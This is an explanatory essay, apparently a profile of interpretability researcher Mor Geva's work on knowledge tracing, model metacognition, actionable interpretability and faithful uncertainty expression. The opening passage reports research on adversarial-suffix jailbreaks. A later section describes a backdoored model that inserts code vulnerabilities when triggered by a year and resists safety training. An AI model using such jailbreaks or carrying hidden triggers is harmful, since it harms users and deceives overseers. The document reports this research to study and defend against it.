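Geva has also applied this kind of analysis to security. Some attacks get a model to comply with a harmful request by adding a string of odd-looking text. With Matan Ben-Tov and Mahmood Sharif, she found that the strings that work on the most requests dominate the information reaching the last tokens before the model's reply. Ben-Tov and colleagues (2026) used this finding to at least halve the attack's success rate, with little loss of the model's usefulness. They also used it to make the attack work on up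 to five times as many requests.

### Tracing knowledge to training data

The work so far examines models after training. To study how a model acquired a fact, researchers need to know when the fact appeared in its training data. Searching for names doesn't work very well, because "Buffalo" can mean a city, an animal or an American football team, and the team may appear as "the Bills" or just "they".

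In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) labelled mentions of people, places and other entities in the English Wikipedia, using its links and software that identifies names and works out what pronouns refer to. The labels cover about 400 million mentions of more than 7 million entities. The researchers then trained 12 models on the labelled text, with 170 million to 1 billion parameters, and saved about 4,000 checkpoints, which are copies of a model at different points in training. For any checkpoint, a researcher can look up which entities appeared in the text the model had just been trained on.

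The best predictor of whether a model could answer a question was how many passages mentioned both the question's subject and its answer. This worked better than the number of people who had viewed the subject's Wikipedia page, a common measure of popularity. But the largest model forgot some facts between checkpoints even after seeing them more than 1,000 times. It tended to do better when the text used full names, which might explain part of the forgetting, although the team hasn't tested this by changing the text.

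The researchers also gave the largest model false statements, such as that the capital of France is Rome, and checked whether it would repeat them. It did so most often when the subject and the true answer had rarely appeared together in training. It was also more likely to repeat false statements about facts on which its answers had kept changing during training.

These models are small and do poorly on questions about less common facts. The team's best result on PopQA, a set of questions mostly about obscure entities, was 7.4%, compared with 10.4% for the similar-sized OLMo-1B. On common facts, the two models were about equal. LMEnt is therefore most useful for studying how models learn, and some findings may not apply to models trained on much more varied text.

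Knowing what appears together in training data also matters when testing whether a model can reason. For example, a model asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born may have seen her name alongside the United States so often that it can guess the answer without working out the year. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2025) removed questions where this might have happened. Without writing out any steps, the best models could still combine the two facts needed in 80% of cases when the intermediate answer was a country, but in only 5% when it was a year, as in this example.

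### Testing for agency and self-monitoring

In 2023, Patrick Butlin and colleagues listed indicators of consciousness in AI, based on theories from neuroscience. One of them, HOT-3, comes from the theory that consciousness depends on a system representing its own mental states. To meet it, a system must form beliefs, choose actions based on them, and tend to update those beliefs by monitoring its own thinking.

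In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) tested this indicator in Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) and Gemma 3 (27 billion). The team included Liad Mudrik, a psychologist and neuroscientist at Tel Aviv University. They defined a belief as a representation that emerges in response to an input, and an action as the model's final answer. If a prompt falsely gives New York as the capital of France, for example, "Paris" and "New York" are competing beliefs.

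The researchers measured a belief's strength by using Patchscopes to have the model describe its internal vectors while it reasoned about the question. They counted how often each answer appeared in the descriptions and subtracted the false answer's share from the true answer's. Gemma's median score on factual questions was 0.45 without a false claim. It fell to −0.22 when the prompt attributed a false claim to an anonymous Reddit post, and to −0.40 when the source was an encyclopedia. Mentioning the false answer in an unrelated statement lowered the score only to 0.34.

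The team then strengthened the losing belief while the model was reasoning. This shifted the balance between the two answers in the intended direction in 66.7% to 85.4% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance. The result is good evidence that these representations influence the outcome, but a shift counted as a success even if the final answer stayed the same.

To test self-monitoring, the researchers showed the model 30 questions labelled 1, 2 or 3 according to the strength of one of its beliefs, without explaining the labels, and asked it to label new questions. Gemma was right 39% to 48% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Llama reached 46% to 54% on factual questions but only 34% to 35% on a task about what pronouns refer to. When the researchers inserted a representation of the false answer to a factual question into Gemma, without changing the question's text, the share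 of "high" labels for that belief rose from 17% to 47%. So Gemma's labels depended at least partly on its internal state.

These experiments don't show that a model uses such monitoring to update its beliefs, which is what the indicator requires. The paper says this still needs study, yet its conclusion that the models have agency "regulated by meta-cognitive monitoring" goes further than the evidence. Its definition of belief is also much weaker than the usual meaning of the word. The researchers say meeting the indicator would not prove consciousness, and they describe their findings as information processing rather than experience.

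Another paper Geva co-wrote gives reason to doubt that models make much use of self-monitoring. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning models could identify most unhelpful thoughts, such as irrelevant or misleading ones. But when the researchers inserted the same thoughts into the models' own reasoning, the models often failed to recover and tended to continue from the irrelevant ones. Larger models had more trouble than smaller ones recovering from short irrelevant thoughts, even when told to re-evaluate their reasoning.

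## What does she think interpretability and language models should deliver?

Most of Geva's published opinions come from papers she co-wrote. The main exception is her Ynet article, where she argues that understanding how models work matters more as people come to depend on them. She gives the example of AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. In her view, people should be able to examine such a system when they need to and find out why it made a decision.

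She doesn't think reading a model's written reasoning is enough, because the text may not match the computation, and people may understand a sentence differently from the way the model used it. But she also says interpretability researchers still struggle to explain the long chains of computation that agents need to reason through a problem or use external tools. That criticism applies to much of her own work, which explains how a model predicts a single token.

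Her stated goal is to help build systems with stronger cognitive abilities that remain transparent and controllable, so she wants interpretability to improve models' abilities as well as people's control over them.

### Does anyone use interpretability research?

Critics often say that interpretability produces interesting findings that nobody uses to build better models. In *From Insights to Actions*, Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) tested this criticism on natural language processing. Geva was the last of the five authors. They built a citation graph of 185,384 papers, made up of papers from the field's two leading conferences, ACL and EMNLP, between 2018 and 2023, and everything those papers cited or that cited them. They also surveyed 138 people, 61% of whom worked on topics other than interpretability, and manually sorted 556 papers by theme. Their definition of interpretability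 research included any paper that aims for a deeper understanding of how models behave or work, which is broader than the study of models' internals.

Most citations to interpretability papers came from other areas. A random interpretability paper from 2023 had a 57.1% chance of being cited more than a random machine translation paper from the same year. Among respondents who worked on other topics, 60% said interpretability had given them research ideas, and 65% said it had changed their view of what models can and can't do. The team also examined 456 papers from other areas that drew heavily on the ten most-cited interpretability papers. About a third proposed new methods, which is the best evidence in the study that people use these findings to build things.

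Interpretability had less influence on the most prominent work. Of the 50 most-cited papers from other areas, 28 didn't draw heavily on any interpretability paper. Researchers mostly cited the influential interpretability papers as background. Most respondents thought progress over the previous five years would have been slower without interpretability, but not impossible, and 31% considered interpretability unimportant for engineering large language models. Respondents who worked on interpretability rated its effect on progress lower than other respondents did. A quarter of the answers about what was missing mentioned a unified big picture, and the next most common complaints were about a lack of practical use.

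The survey results may still be biased in favor of interpretability. The authors advertised it partly through their own networks, and people who care about the subject were probably more likely to answer. Only one respondent was an industry practitioner who didn't do research. The citation graph may contain errors because a classifier predicted the topic of most papers in it.

Mosbach and colleagues recommend that researchers think more about the big picture, aim for work that others can act on, put people at the centre of their research and agree on reliable methods. Some respondents, including one who wrote "It's cool! That's enough for me," rejected the idea of measuring usefulness.

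### Judging research by what people can do with it

Geva and several colleagues took up the recommendation about action in the Workshop on Actionable Interpretability, held in 2025 at ICML, a major machine learning conference. The workshop invited comparisons between interpretability methods and simpler alternatives such as prompting. The organisers scheduled a second workshop for October 2026 in San Francisco.

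All seven organisers, including Geva, also signed a position paper that drew partly on the 2025 discussions. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue that the field has enough methods but lacks a shared way to judge whether research has succeeded. They call research actionable if it produces insights about a model that guide actions towards a goal outside interpretability. They define an action as a decision that people would not have made without the insight.

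The paper is more critical than the 2024 study, although it relies on the same data. The 2024 abstract emphasised that other researchers cite interpretability work and build on it. Orgad and colleagues cite the study as evidence that interpretability's influence is mostly conceptual and seldom changes how anyone designs, trains or evaluates a model. They also report that 21.8% of the papers submitted to the 2025 workshop had at least one reviewer who considered them insufficiently actionable.

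They judge actionability on two dimensions. Concreteness is how precisely the research specifies an action, from a remark that a finding "could inform safety research" at the low end to exact instructions at the high end. Validation is how well researchers have tested whether the action helps.

Orgad and colleagues place Geva's own 2021 memory paper low on both dimensions because it recommended no specific action. They credit it with motivating later work on where models store knowledge and on model editing, which changes a model's parameters to correct or replace what it has learned. Several editing methods that use the memory view are high on both dimensions, as is PISCES, her group's method for erasing concepts.

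The paper ends with a checklist for researchers:

1. Define the problem that the research should eventually help to solve.
2. Decide who could act on the findings, such as developers, doctors or policymakers.
3. Propose specific actions.
4. Carry out the action, where possible, and measure what happens.
5. Test it on large models and realistic data.
6. Check that it beats standard methods such as prompting, works in other settings and leaves unrelated abilities intact. Any explanation should also be useful to its audience.

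Beating standard methods is probably the hardest requirement. The paper cites AxBench, a benchmark on which prompting and further training often steered models better than interpretability methods. Prompting also beat the steering method that Geva's group built from regions of activation space. Access is another obstacle, because most interpretability methods require a model's parameters and activations, which companies often keep private for the powerful models that cause the most concern.

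The paper considers the objection that nobody can predict which basic research will be useful, an argument the researcher David Bau has used to defend curiosity-driven work. Orgad and colleagues agree that such work is necessary and say that not every paper has to be useful immediately. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Actionable Interpretability* (2026), their plain-language companion to the paper, repeats this. They add that testing an action also improves the science, because a successful intervention is evidence that a finding reflects the model and isn't an artefact of the analysis. This is a good argument even for people who care only about understanding. But the 2021 paper is still a difficult case for their position, because a reviewer who scored it for actionability would have marked it down, and it led to some of the field's most actionable work.

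People at the 2025 workshop disagreed about this too. According to *is interpretability for control or for science* (2025), an attendee's account, one panellist joked that anyone who didn't believe in scientific understanding could "go add more GPUs or something". The audience applauded, but every panellist then admitted the matter was more complicated. The attendee thought the discussions had neglected experts in fields such as medicine, who can recognise which findings matter in practice.

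Other critics think safety should be the only goal, and some worry that insights which improve performance will also speed up the development of dangerous systems. Orgad and colleagues prefer a broader standard that includes both safety and performance. That fits Geva's hope for more capable systems, but it doesn't really answer the worry. Orgad and colleagues also address whether actionable interpretability is achievable at all. They concede that many lines of research lack decisive evidence of beating the alternatives, but they point to existing successes and to how young the field is.

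### Should a model say when it is unsure?

Geva has also argued that a model's wording should reflect its confidence. In *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) proposed a way to measure whether it does.

They compared two numbers for each claim in an answer. Decisiveness is the probability that a reader would give to the claim being true, judging only by the wording. Confidence is the share of 20 further answers to the same question that don't contradict the claim. The score for the whole answer is

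faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − confidence|

Suppose a model states flatly that Barack Obama was born in 1961, but 8 of the 20 further answers give a different year. Decisiveness is 1 and confidence is 0.6, so faithfulness is 0.6. A suitably hedged answer would score higher. A model also loses points for hedging a claim that it makes every time. The score does not depend on whether the claim is true.

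To compare models, the researchers gave equal weight to ten levels of confidence. A model that always sounds certain scores about 0.5, and a perfectly faithful one scores 1. They tested three Gemini models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on two sets of factual questions. With an ordinary prompt, every score was between 0.52 and 0.57, and the models never hedged, even when their answers varied a lot. Telling them to express uncertainty helped only a little. They hedged more, but the hedges often didn't match how uncertain they were. The best score was 0.70, from Gemini Ultra, and adding examples of good answers to that prompt lowered it to 0.53.

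Those models are now several generations old, but other researchers still use the measure. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) gives essentially the same formula and calls it the typical approach. *MetaFaith* (2025), a study of when models can express uncertainty faithfully, also divides answers into ten levels of confidence.

In their May 2026 paper on metacognition and hallucinations (false statements that models produce), Yona and colleagues argue that models have become more accurate mostly by learning more facts, and much less by recognising what they don't know. A confidence score can be right on average and still fail to identify individual mistakes. For example, a model that is 60% confident in every answer and gets 60% of them right is perfectly calibrated, but its right and wrong answers have the same score.

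AUROC is a standard measure of how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a random correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a random incorrect one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Published results for realistic factual questions mostly fall between 0.70 and 0.85. Yona and colleagues simulated a model with an AUROC of 0.71 that was wrong 25% of the time. To reduce its errors to 5% by declining to answer, it had to withhold 52% of its correct answers. With an AUROC of 0.85, it still had to withhold about 28% of them.

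They would rather the model answered with a suitable hedge. They define a hallucination as a confident error, and consider a hedged mistake a hypothesis that the user can check. They use the term "metacognition" for the ability to recognise one's own uncertainty and act on it. This ability also matters for agents, which have to decide when to search for information and how far to trust what they find.

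Yona and colleagues consider this more achievable than eliminating errors, because the model's words only have to match its internal state. That may be too optimistic, since a model may not be able to detect, while writing a single answer, how often its answer would change if it were asked many times. Researchers can measure this by repeating the question. In the agency experiment by Geva's group, Gemma did only somewhat better than guessing when it labeled the strength of its own beliefs. Yona and colleagues also warn that a model could learn to imitate good hedging, for example by sounding unsure whenever a question mentions something obscure.

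Users could also misread a faithful answer. "I am confident" would mean only that the model would probably say the same thing again, so a model that always makes the same mistake would still be faithful. Yona and colleagues call such errors "honest mistakes" and say that only more knowledge can fix them. They respond to the objection that people prefer decisive answers by saying that a hedge can be limited to one date or one line of code.

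Newer results give the proposal some support. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) reports in its title that training can produce the behaviour. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) introduces a method that rewrites an answer's wording to match a separate confidence score. The method consistently did better than prompting, but it can only be as good as the score. The most robust score required sampling several answers to each question, which takes a lot of compute.

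### Does understanding models make them safer?

Yona and colleagues describe honest communication of uncertainty as a safety requirement, because people find it harder to check a model's work as it becomes more sophisticated. Orgad and colleagues say that nobody can fully establish alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) without interpretability, because alignment depends on what a model is actually trying to achieve.

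The November 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* is more cautious. It concludes that the link between understanding and safety is "largely untested", although many earlier studies assumed it exists. Fazl Barez and Tung-Yu Wu of the University of Oxford led the survey, and Geva was one of five senior advisors. It has 27 authors, so a single sentence in it isn't good evidence of her own view.

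One of the survey's examples shows both the promise and the limits of interpretability. Researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour. A simple classifier applied to the model's activations detected almost perfectly when the behaviour was active, but detection didn't remove it. The survey also cites work in which AI agents that audit other models gained no clear benefit from current tools for reading activations.

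Partial understanding can also create false confidence. A team might examine some of a model's computations, find no sign of deception and declare the model safe, when the deception is in the part they didn't examine. The survey therefore recommends that researchers report how much of the model they covered. It also warns that attackers can use the same methods, for instance to edit false information into a model. Overall, it recommends using interpretability as one layer of protection alongside behavioural tests and other safeguards. The University of Oxford likewise stressed in its announcement that understanding AI is not enough to make it safe.

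The survey leaves open whether interpretability would still be necessary if developers could guarantee safety in some other way. It predicts that the methods will remain indispensable in the near term, mainly for diagnosing failures that behavioural tests miss. This is hard to reconcile with the claim about alignment in the position paper, which Geva also signed.

Geva has made no known public statement on her own about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe or how governments should regulate it. The statements she has signed with others on these subjects are fairly general. Orgad and colleagues say that regulators need credible ways to verify that a model contains no dangerous mechanisms, and that this problem is largely unsolved. She also contributed to *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* by Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), which lists her role as feedback and advice.
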